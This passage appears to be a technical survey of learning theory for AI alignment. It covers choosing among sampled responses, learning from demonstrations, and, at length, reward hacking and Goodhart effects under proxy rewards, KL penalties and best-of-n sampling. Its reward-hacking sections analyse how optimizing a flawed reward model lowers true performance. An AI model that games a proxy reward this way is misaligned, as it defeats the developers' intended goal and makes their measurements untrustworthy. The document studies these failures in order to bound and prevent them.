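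A class of rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this stays true when labels are noisy. A large enough sample then gives accurate estimates of all the rules' error rates simultaneously. If the dimension is infinite, the labels a learner has seen may not constrain the unseen labels at all.

### Choosing among sampled responses

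In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (August 2026), Hanneke, Wang and Xu found a dimension of this kind for reward functions. Their rewards are binary, 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. On almost every prompt, the reference policy gives a good response with probability at least γ. The training data consist of m prompts with k sampled responses each, all labelled good or bad. Such labels are easy to get when a program can check the answers, for instance by running tests on code. The learner then gets k responses to a new prompt and must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. They call this inference-time alignment because the learner doesn't change the model.

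Hanneke, Wang and Xu prove that a class of reward functions is learnable in their setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d triples, each made up of a prompt and two responses to it. The class shatters the set if, for every way of picking one response from each triple, some reward function in the class makes all the picked responses good and all the others bad.

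One half of the proof shows that a class of infinite dimension is unlearnable. Take a large number d of shattered triples, let the reference policy sample their responses evenly, and toss a coin for each triple to decide which response is good. The learner sees the results of at most mk tosses in training. If d is more than 4mk², then with probability at least 3/4, all k test responses come from triples not seen in training. Whichever response the learner picks is then bad with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 3/8.

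For the other half, the learner learns a comparator instead of estimating the reward function. A comparator is a rule that takes two responses to a prompt and picks the good one if exactly one is good. Pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad impose no condition on the comparator, so the learner discards them. Theorists call a rule defined on only some inputs a partial concept, and *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024) notes that the VC dimension determines learnability for partial concepts too. The VC dimension of the comparators equals the alignment dimension of the reward class.

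The comparator comes from a one-inclusion graph. Each node is one way the class can label the training pairs and the new pair together, and an edge joins two nodes that differ on a single pair. If the training labels allow either answer for the new pair, an edge joins the two possible labelings. Each edge has a direction fixed in advance, and the learner chooses the labeling it points to. For a class of VC dimension d, the edges can be directed so that at most d point away from any node. With n training pairs, the expected error is then at most d/(n + 1).

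At test time the learner runs a tournament among the k responses. It compares every pair, gives the winner of each comparison a point, and returns a response with the most points. Suppose G of the responses are good and B are bad, with G at least 1, and the comparator is right about every pair of one good and one bad response. Each good response beats all the bad ones, so it has at least B points. Each bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it has at most B − 1. The returned response is therefore good, however the comparator chooses between two good responses or two bad ones, even if those choices are cyclic.

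The tournament can go wrong if all k responses are bad or if the comparator misjudges a mixed pair, and the proof allows a probability of ε/2 for each. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the first condition requires

k ≥ (1/γ) · ln(2/ε) = 10 · ln 40,

or 37 responses. These form 666 pairs, so the comparator may misjudge only about 1 random pair in 27,000. The number of training prompts therefore grows as d · k²/ε, which is 27,380 · d here, leaving out constants and logarithms. If the reference policy gives a good response only once in a thousand times, k rises to 3,689 and the number of prompts to 272 million · d.

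The smallest sufficient sample size is still unknown. As described, the procedure trains on one random pair per prompt, so two labelled responses per prompt would be enough and the other 35 are unnecessary. Hanneke, Wang and Xu conjecture that the same dimension may also determine what a learner can do with one labelled response per prompt.

### Why not fit a reward function first?

A more obvious method is to fit a binary reward function to the labels and then pick the sampled response it scores highest. Hanneke, Wang and Xu give examples where this fails even though the class is easy to learn.

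Suppose there are infinitely many prompts with two possible responses each. Response A is always good, while B is good on some arbitrary set of prompts. The class of possible reward functions has infinite VC dimension, because knowing whether B is good on one prompt doesn't help predict whether it is good on any other. Its alignment dimension is 0, because no reward function in the class makes B good and A bad. A learner therefore needs no data if it picks A whenever A is among the samples, and B otherwise. But if B is in fact always bad, a reward function that fits the training labels perfectly may still rate both responses good on every new prompt, and a learner that uses it and breaks ties the wrong way picks B every time.

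A better way of breaking ties would fix that example. In the next one, each response can be thought of as a recommended driving speed from 1 to 101 km/h. Each road has its own limit between 1 and 100, and every speed up to the limit is good. On a new road, the reference policy recommends either the limit or 1 km/h more, equally often. A learner that sees both recommendations picks the slower one, and the alignment dimension is again 0. Another learner has to rate every speed good or bad before it sees the two recommendations. If it rates everything up to 60 as good, it can separate the two only when the limit is exactly 60. With all limits equally likely and ties broken at random, it picks the wrong speed 49.5% of the time, and no other set of binary ratings does better. A numerical score that falls with speed would solve this example, but whether numerical scores are enough in general is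 an open question.

Pessimism, which let the learner with linear rewards succeed in the previous section, also works for the speeds. A pessimistic learner rates a response good only if it is good under every reward function that fits the evidence, which includes knowing that at least one recommendation is good. Pessimism fails if we change the example of A and B so that they swap roles on one unknown prompt. Either response might then be bad on any new prompt, so a pessimistic learner rates both bad and has no basis for choosing between them.

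This class has alignment dimension 1 and is still easy to learn. The learner can pick A unless the training data show that A is bad on the current prompt. It then makes an avoidable mistake only if the exceptional prompt appears with A among the samples and that combination never appeared in training. After 100 training prompts, the probability of this is below 0.4%, however common the exceptional prompt is.

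### Learning from good answers alone

Developers often have only demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with one correct answer, and no examples of bad answers. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of RLHF, uses this data. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) ask what a learner can do with demonstrations if it knows a finite class containing the true reward function but nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

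Fine-tuning normally chooses the policy by maximum likelihood. This works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class, but it can fail if only the reward function belongs to such a class. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers and there are two candidate reward functions. Answers 1 to 11 are correct under the true one, and answers 1 and 12 to 20 are correct under the other. The demonstrator always gives answer 1. For each reward function, the learner considers the policy that chooses evenly among the answers that are correct under that function. Answer 1 has probability 1/11 under the policy for the true reward and 1/10 under the other, so maximum likelihood selects the wrong policy no matter how many demonstrations there are. That policy answers incorrectly 90% of the time.

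Allowing every policy that is correct under some candidate reward function causes a different failure. A policy can maximize the likelihood by copying the demonstrated answers on the training prompts, yet on new prompts it may give any answer accepted by some candidate that the demonstrations have not ruled out.

Letting the candidates vote works better. In the simplest version, the learner gives the answer that the largest number of surviving candidates accept, then removes every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer. This can take almost as many mistakes as there are candidates. Joshi and colleagues bring the number down to a logarithm by weighting the votes. Every candidate starts with weight 1, and the learner gives the answer with the most weight behind it. After seeing the demonstrated answer, it

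- sets the weight of every candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer to 0;
- doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own;
- leaves the other weights alone.

The total weight never grows, because the candidates that accepted the learner's answer had at least as much total weight as those that accepted the demonstrated one. The candidates that accept only the learner's answer, which all drop to 0, therefore weigh at least as much as those that double. The true reward function's weight doubles with each mistake the learner makes, so after M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total. For 1,000 candidates, the learner can make at most 9 mistakes, although it never finds out which of its answers were wrong.

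When prompts are drawn at random, the learner goes through the demonstrations once, keeps the policy it had at each step, and answers each new prompt with one of these policies chosen at random. The number of demonstrations it needs grows as ln N/ε, where N is the number of candidate reward functions, and does not depend on how many answers are possible or correct. The learner finds a policy that does well under every candidate consistent with the demonstrations, without identifying the true reward function.

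### Returning several answers

If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, the rate worsens from 1/ε to 1/ε². In *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove that a learner that returns one answer cannot avoid this, but one that returns two or more can. They use the pass@k criterion, which scores a set of k answers by its best answer, and compare this score with that of the demonstrator's single answer.

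To see why allowing a second answer helps so much, suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. To do nearly as well with a single answer, a learner has to identify the more common one, and the difference from 50% reaches two standard errors only after about 2,500 demonstrations. If the learner may return two answers, it can return both without any data.

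The table gives sufficient numbers of demonstrations, from the published bounds, for 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence.

| Answers returned | Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Source of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always correct | 3,500 | Joshi and colleagues |
| 1 | Any | 840,000 | Joshi and colleagues |
| 2 | Any | 900 | Chakraborty and Ma |
| 10 | Any | 480 | Chakraborty and Ma |

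For k of 2 or more, the number of demonstrations grows as ln N/ln k, plus a confidence term that does not depend on k. Going from two answers to ten therefore helps much less than going from one to two. The gain from a larger k can disappear if a single policy has to match the demonstrator under all the candidates at once, though the 1/ε rate remains.

These guarantees are useful when someone can recognize the right answer in the set, as with a program that has to pass tests. In the example with two answers, returning both doesn't help the user choose between them. The tournament learner makes that choice, but it needs examples of bad responses to learn how.

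### Infinite classes

When a class has infinitely many candidates, ln N is infinite and these bounds give no guarantee. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) determines which classes are still learnable if no prompt has more than ℓ correct answers and the true reward function is in the class. The demonstrator may show only answers that several candidates have in common, so the learner has to give answers that all of those candidates accept. The paper therefore considers combinations of up to ℓ + 1 candidates, where a combination accepts an answer only if all its members do. A class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the class of these combinations is learnable from complete lists of correct answers.

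This condition can fail even for a class that looks simple. Suppose the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. One candidate accepts 2 and 3 on every prompt. Every other candidate accepts 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. A learner who sees the complete list of correct answers for one prompt can tell which kind of candidate is true, and can then give the same correct answer on every prompt. But if the demonstrator never answers 1, both kinds can produce the same demonstrations. On a new prompt, answering 1 is then always wrong if the first candidate is true, and answering 2 or 3 is wrong half the time if one of the others is. The best compromise is to answer 1 a third of the time, which gives an error rate of one third in both cases.

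Even learnable classes can require many demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues show that about 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations are enough for any learnable class and that some classes need that many. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 8,000 demonstrations when ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 3, whereas complete lists would require about 20.

The limit ℓ on the number of good responses is hard to justify for language, since a correct proof can have millions of wordings. Hanneke and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no dimension of the usual kind, which depends only on the finite parts of a class, is finite exactly when the class is learnable. The alignment dimension doesn't need the limit because the learner only has to choose among k candidates from the reference policy.

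### A truth outside the class

A class of yes-or-no rules can be learned if its VC dimension is finite, whether or not the class contains the truth. For learning from demonstrations, however, *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) gives a class of only three candidates for which regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds when the truth is outside the class.

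Hanneke and colleagues adapt their argument to random samples. Take a single prompt and three candidates, which accept the answers {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. What is actually acceptable varies, perhaps because users differ. Two thirds of the time both 2 and 3 are acceptable, and one third of the time only 1 is. A demonstrator who chooses evenly among the acceptable answers gives 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The learner should avoid 1, but the demonstrations would look the same if 2 or 3 were the answer to avoid, so it can do no better than guess evenly among the three. Its guess is wrong 4/9 of the time, while an answer from the best candidate is wrong 3/9 of the time. This difference remains even with unlimited demonstrations.

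Pour and colleagues show that if the number of possible answers is finite and the learner also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable, regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T. This is a reason to have people or programs check a model's answers even when correct demonstrations are plentiful.

Nobody has extended the alignment dimension in this way. The theorem assumes the true reward function is in the class and every label is correct, so it covers neither annotators who make mistakes nor Bradley-Terry comparisons. It also covers only binary rewards, whereas the results for finite classes allow any reward between 0 and 1. Hanneke, Wang and Xu consider real-valued rewards with comparisons the more significant and difficult extension. One obstacle is that "gives a good response with probability at least γ" has no obvious counterpart when the quality of a response is a matter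 of degree.

Computation is also an obstacle. For 1,000 training pairs and an alignment dimension of 10, the one-inclusion graph can have more than 10²³ nodes. The weighted vote needs a weight for every candidate, so a reward model with 100 one-bit parameters would require about 10³⁰ weights. Joshi and colleagues expect that heuristic simplifications could make their method practical, but they leave open which reward class to use for a language model.

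## How much harm an error in the reward can do

A learned reward function is almost never exactly right, but developers optimize it anyway. The strictest requirement for such a proxy is that increasing it never lowers the true reward.

### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this demand into a definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

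J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise they are unhackable. Ties do no harm, so an unhackable proxy may be indifferent between policies that the true reward separates.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that values them equally is also hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth 3.

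Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half is worth 0.5 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite environment, if two reward functions are unhackable over all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), then either they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a linear function of its visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions discounted. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one and lowers the other, and randomized policies can make any such change. The result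 also holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, because those sets still allow small changes in every direction.

Because a finite set of policies has gaps between its members, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided at least two policies in the set behave differently. We can find one by gradually rotating the true reward towards a reward that disagrees with it and stopping when the first pair of policies ties. This result covers the deterministic policies of a finite environment but not the policies of a language model, which samples its responses and whose training shifts their probabilities by small amounts.

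A reward model fitted to noisy comparisons will not rank all policies correctly, so practically every learned reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", and recommend validating the resulting policy before deployment. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than their theorem supports. They acknowledge that a proxy and a true reward count as a hackable pair even if they reverse the order of two policies by a tiny margin. The pair also counts if the only policies that reveal the disagreement score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, and optimization is unlikely to find those. Because almost every proxy is hackable under this definition, it does not distinguish good proxies from bad ones.

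### A distance that tracks regret

Measuring the harm requires a better distance than the Euclidean one, which can put equivalent rewards far apart and opposite rewards close together. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, standardize the two rewards before comparing them. A STARC metric takes three steps:

1. Remove the differences due to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which never affect the ranking of policies. One way is to fix a policy π and replace the reward of action a in state s with E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s), where V^π is the expected return of π. This is how much better the action is than what π would do on average.
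2. Divide the result by its size, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardized rewards.

For responses to a single prompt, the first step can be to subtract the average reward. If three responses have true rewards (0, 1, 2) and proxy rewards (0, 2, 1), subtracting the average and scaling to length 1 gives (−0.71, 0, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0). Half the Euclidean distance between these vectors is 0.5. This version of the metric equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the vectors, here 60 degrees. Skalse and Abate treat 0.5 as roughly the distance between unrelated rewards, but by this formula orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart, so this proxy is bad but a little better than an unrelated one.

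STARC metrics measure the distance d between a proxy reward and the true reward, and this distance bounds regret from above and below. If optimization changes the policy without lowering the proxy reward, the loss of true reward is at most U · d times the range of the true reward (the best policy's value minus the worst policy's), where U is a constant for the environment. For any two rewards, some such change loses at least L · d times that range, where L is another constant. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

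For a single prompt the upper bound takes one line. Let u₁ and u₂ be the standardized true and proxy rewards, and let Δ = π₁ − π₂ be the difference between the two lists of probabilities. The proxy does not fall, so u₂·Δ ≤ 0, and

u₁·Δ ≤ (u₁ − u₂)·Δ ≤ ‖u₁ − u₂‖ · ‖Δ‖ ≤ 2d · √2.

Multiplying by the length of the centred true reward, √2 in the example, gives an upper bound of 2 on the loss, which is the whole range of the true reward. The largest possible loss is actually 1.5, which comes from switching from always giving the third response to an even mix of the first two. This switch leaves the proxy at 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 0.5. Fully optimizing the proxy would select the second response and lose only 1, so the policy at the end of training is not always the worst.

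Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both kinds of bound agrees with theirs up to constant factors, and they consider the question of how to measure the difference essentially settled. But the constants matter. Suppose there are a million responses, half worth 1 and half worth −1, and a proxy that is right except that it scores one bad response slightly above all the good ones. The distance in the version above is about 0.001, yet optimizing the proxy selects a response worth −1 instead of 1. A version based on the largest single difference would be large here. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, as the theorem says, but that factor grows with the number of responses.

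In simulations with 49,152 pairs of rewards, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a STARC metric and 0.78 for each of two earlier distances. Estimating the distance is harder in environments too large to enumerate. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. For comparison, the estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71. The estimates ranked the candidate rewards sensibly but were too inaccurate to support a regret bound.

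### When to stop

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. To see how often this happens, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated environments on blends of the true reward and an unrelated one. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell as optimization continued. The rewards were random, so the percentage may not apply to learned reward models, but the explanation for the fall does not depend on that randomness.

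The visit counts that an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces. Optimization first moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a face, and then has to move along that face. The larger the angle between this new direction and the proxy's direction, the more the true reward can fall.

Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward, after removing harmless differences, is at most θ. A change in visit counts is then certain not to lower the true reward exactly when

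(gain in proxy) / (size of the change) ≥ sin θ · ‖proxy‖.

Dividing the left side by ‖proxy‖ gives the cosine of the angle between the change and the proxy. The condition therefore requires this angle plus θ to be at most 90 degrees, which ensures that the change does not lower any reward the developer has not ruled out.

For example, let responses A, B and C have proxy rewards 0, 0.9 and 1, and let θ be 20 degrees. The right side is then 0.27. Moving from always giving A to an even mix of B and C raises the proxy reward by 0.95 over a distance of 1.22. That is 0.78 per unit, which is above 0.27, so the move is safe. Moving from the mix to always giving C adds only 0.05 over a distance of 0.71, or 0.07 per unit, so the developer should stop at the mix. If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.9, which is about 10 degrees from the proxy, the second move would lower the true reward from 0.95 to 0.9.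 If the proxy is correct, stopping at the mix gives up 0.05 of reward.

It is hard to know θ. If it could be as large as 60 degrees, only changes within 30 degrees of the proxy's own direction are safe, and optimization may have to stop almost at once. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. The stopping rule only partly answers this argument. It finds a point that is still safe, but that point may come long before any harm. The rule also requires the kind of mathematical description of the error that the paper says is missing, and no such description exists for language models.

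### Staying close to the reference policy

What developers can measure is a reward model's average error on responses like those in its training data. Let r be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, and ε the root-mean-square error of r̂ on the reference policy's responses. The earlier bound on how far a reward model can misjudge a policy then has a one-line proof. For any policy π,

|E_π[r̂ − r]| = |E_ref[(π/π_ref) · (r̂ − r)]| ≤ √C · ε, where C = E_ref[(π/π_ref)²].

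The equality rewrites an average over π as a weighted average over π_ref, and the inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz. Here the coverage coefficient is C, and the bound depends on its square root.

In best-of-n sampling, the simplest case, the reference policy produces n responses and the system returns the one with the highest r̂. A response has only n chances to appear, so it becomes at most n times as likely as under the reference policy, and C is at most n. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the bound is √100 · 0.1 = 1, which holds trivially when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

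Using the rank of each response's score gives a slightly tighter bound. Best-of-n makes the response at quantile u of the scores n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, and averaging the square of this factor gives C ≤ n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. For n = 100 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound on how far the model overestimates the average reward falls to 0.71. The actual overestimate can come close to this. Suppose 1% of responses have a true reward of 0 but get a score of 1, while the model scores all other responses correctly and below 1. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.1. A hundred samples include at least one of the misscored responses 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns one, so the model overestimates the average reward of the returned responses by 0.63.

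Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much of this loss any method can avoid. They measure loss relative to a good policy π* whose value of C is C*. For any value of C* of at least 16, every method, however much computation it uses, loses at least ¼ · √C* · ε for some true reward and some reward model with error ε. With ε = 0.1 and C* = 100, this worst-case loss is at least 0.25.

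Best-of-n comes close to this limit if n is well chosen and π* makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference policy does. With n samples, one could imitate a draw from π* by accepting each sample with a suitable probability, and this fails with probability at most e^(−n/M). Best-of-n returns something that scores at least as high as the accepted sample. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret against π* is therefore at most

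e^(−n/M) + √M · ε + √(n²/(2n − 1)) · ε.

The table works this out for M = 10 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Failing to find a good response | Misjudging π* | Misjudging the chosen response | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 46 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

The rise at the bottom is over-optimization, and Huang and colleagues prove that it can actually happen and isn't just a weakness of the bound. They also show that best-of-n falls short of the limit when π* has a modest C* but makes a few responses vastly more likely. Drawing enough samples to find those responses also turns up more of the reward model's mistakes.

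Their alternative maximizes E_π[r̂] − (β/2) · C, which penalizes the coverage coefficient directly. The solution is

π(y)/π_ref(y) = max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The objective is a pessimistic estimate of the true reward, because √C · ε is never more than βC/2 + ε²/(2β). Setting β = ε/√C* makes the regret at most 2√C* · ε, which is within a factor of eight of the unavoidable loss. The method draws samples from the reference policy and accepts some of them, so extra samples make it more accurate without making it more aggressive. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method levelled off. But the developer still has to choose β, which means having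 some idea of ε.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, starts from the observation that unhackability is far too strict, and looks for a definition of reward hacking with a reasonable notion of a proxy and a threshold for the true reward. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on what the reference policy does, and hacking occurs if optimizing it leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. The argument above carries over. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and write the proxy as ρ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder, where ρ is the correlation. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the remainder gives

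gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)(C − 1))].

If the proxy's correlation with the true reward is ρ = 0.8 and its scores follow a normal distribution, best-of-n is guaranteed to gain at least 0.27 standard deviations of true reward at n = 2, about 0.45 at n = 5 and 0.19 at n = 16. At n = 32, no gain is guaranteed. A correlation of 0.8 would look respectable on a test set, but it justifies choosing among only a handful of samples.

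### Why a small KL divergence can be misleading

Developers usually limit the KL divergence rather than C. For best-of-100, C can be about 50 while the KL divergence is ln 100 − 0.99, or 3.6. The divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes, so a response that was almost impossible before adds little to it.

If the proxy reward greatly overestimates a few responses, a policy can score much higher on the proxy with no gain in true reward, even if its KL divergence from the reference policy is small. Suppose the proxy overestimates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and the error is independent of the true reward. Errors above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that gives one of these responses a thousandth of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence of about 0.03.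 Its average proxy reward is at least 1,000 higher than the reference policy's, but its average true reward is the same. More generally, a policy that gives responses with errors above t with probability 1/√t gains at least √t in average proxy reward, while its KL divergence stays below 3 ln t/√t. As t grows, the gain increases without limit and the divergence approaches zero.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the base model, however strong the KL penalty is. If the error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the true reward of the optimal policy grow without limit. When the error is normally distributed, each unit of probability moved to errors above t adds about t²/2 to the KL divergence but only about t to the proxy reward,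 so the penalty outweighs the gain once t is large enough. In the heavy-tailed example, the same shift adds only about 3 ln t to the divergence.

A small KL divergence still limits how often behaviour changes. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.03 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.13, so the average of a true reward between 0 and 1 cannot fall by more than 0.13. If true losses are unbounded, a small divergence no longer limits how far the average can fall. If the thousandth of responses in the example each do a million units of harm, the average falls by 1,000.

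Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in the real world. Bounding the reward model's output also rules out heavy tails, but bounded errors can still do a lot of damage when the KL penalty is weak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for how much true reward is lost by training on a proxy r̂ instead of the true reward r. The formula depends on exp((r̂ − r)/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the proxy overestimates one response by 0.5 and scores the others correctly, training makes that response 148 times too likely relative to the others at β = 0.1, and 22,000 times at β = 0.05.

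The loss is also at most a constant times the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy. For rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant can be as large as e²⁰/0.1, or about 5 billion. The bound implies that the loss goes to zero as the error does, but at ordinary settings it is too large to be useful.

One practical consequence is that averaging several reward models can bring the policy's true reward closer to the ideal. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks at a rate of 1/√n for n models if the models' errors are independent and cancel on average. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, and models fine-tuned from the same base model probably share many. Another consequence is that developers can predict the effect of a proxy before training on it. They sample responses from the reference policy, have a trusted judge score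 them, and weight each score by exp(r̂/β). About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough in the experiments, though smaller values of β required more. However, a sample of that size would almost never contain the one response in 10¹⁸ that causes the trouble.

### How much a safe proxy has to contain

All these bounds take the error as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain about what people want before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it.

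In their model, a designer fixes a proxy over outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A policy chosen in ignorance, such as an untrained network controlling a robot, is mostly harmless because the robot falls over. Expert pursuit of an arbitrary goal is taken to be much worse, with a value near zero. Marklund and colleagues count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. They prove that avoiding catastrophe on average requires

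I(r; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V†, v).

I(r; r̂) is the mutual information between r and r̂, a lower limit on the number of bits the designer must supply. An agent that aims at one particular outcome achieves it with probability at most p, averaged over possible environments. The number v is the average value of pursuing the best arbitrary goal, plus half a standard deviation. The last factor is the KL divergence between the outcome distributions of two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

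A simplified version explains the factor 1/p. Each outcome is independently safe with probability v, and the outcomes fall into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer does not know which one, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most groups. With v = 0.01, V† = 0.5 and p = 10⁻⁶, this takes about 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is not too much for any developer. Marklund and colleagues get an astronomical figure by assuming that each safe outcome takes terabytes to specify and that the designer must provide for millions or billions of them. But the factor in the theorem measures how rare safe outcomes are, and it can be small even though a full description of an outcome might well take terabytes. For the factor to reach a terabyte, fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of 8 trillion would have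 to be safe. This is conceivable if outcomes are long streams of data and nearly all streams are noise, though a proxy would not need terabytes to recognize noise.

The result therefore depends on assuming that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Rewards with structure can need far less information. For example, a linear reward with 50 weights of 16 bits each can be specified in 800 bits. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards that are constant within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow groups, but a broad group, such as every future in which the power stays on, is attainable almost everywhere, so 1/p is close to 1. Such a group also contains terrible futures that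 a capable agent might find. It remains an open question whether a simple description can pick out a broad group of outcomes that are all acceptable.

Two other premises look weaker. The theorem assumes that what people value is independent of which outcomes are attainable, but people acquired their values in the actual world, and many outcomes they like resemble the present, which is attainable. It also assumes that the designer fixes the proxy without knowing anything about the environment. In the simplified version, a designer who knew which group was attainable would need about 2 bits instead of 2.3 million. Developers do collect feedback on what their models do, and Marklund and colleagues themselves suggest updating the proxy as the agent acts.

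A companion result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is more hopeful. It assumes that the best policies one could choose in ignorance of the true reward sometimes differ in true value. Then for any positive number of bits, however small, the designer can specify a proxy with which the agent, at some level of optimization pressure, does better than any policy chosen in ignorance. The agent is subject to a KL penalty for departing from an even mix of the best ignorant policies. As the pressure starts to rise from zero, true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the policies' proxy values and their true values, so a proxy with a positive covariance helps at first. The theorem does not show how to find the right pressure or how large the gain would be, and the gain could be tiny.

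### Repairing a proxy

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) studies a designer who starts with a flawed proxy reward and learns a correction g to add to it. In each round, the method trains a policy on the corrected reward, has annotators compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and refits g. The fit discourages changes where the original proxy already matched the annotators' preferences. Where it did not, the fit is biased toward lowering the reward of the rejected run rather than raising that of the preferred one, since designers' rewards are more often too generous than too harsh.

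This procedure collects data on what the current policy does. If half the new runs come from that policy, the coverage factor for judging it is at most √2, whatever the reference policy does. Retraining then changes the policy's behavior, so the method needs several rounds.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first assumes that returns are linear in known features, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and that the method explores other policies when the usual comparisons would reveal too little. Total regret over T rounds then grows as √T, so the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T. This matches, up to constants, the guarantee for an earlier method that starts without a proxy, so the theorem does not show that starting with one saves any comparisons.

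The second guarantee needs no extra exploration. If a round of retraining leaves the policy unchanged, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, annotators have compared the two policies' runs, and the corrected reward agrees with all their answers. Since the policy is optimal under that reward, annotators cannot have preferred any of the reference policy's runs to its own, so its average true reward is at least as high. This assumes that annotators compare every possible pair of runs, make no mistakes, and judge each run by how far its actions fell short of optimal ones. Nothing guarantees that the policy ever stops changing, and if the reference policy is poor, the final policy may be just as poor.

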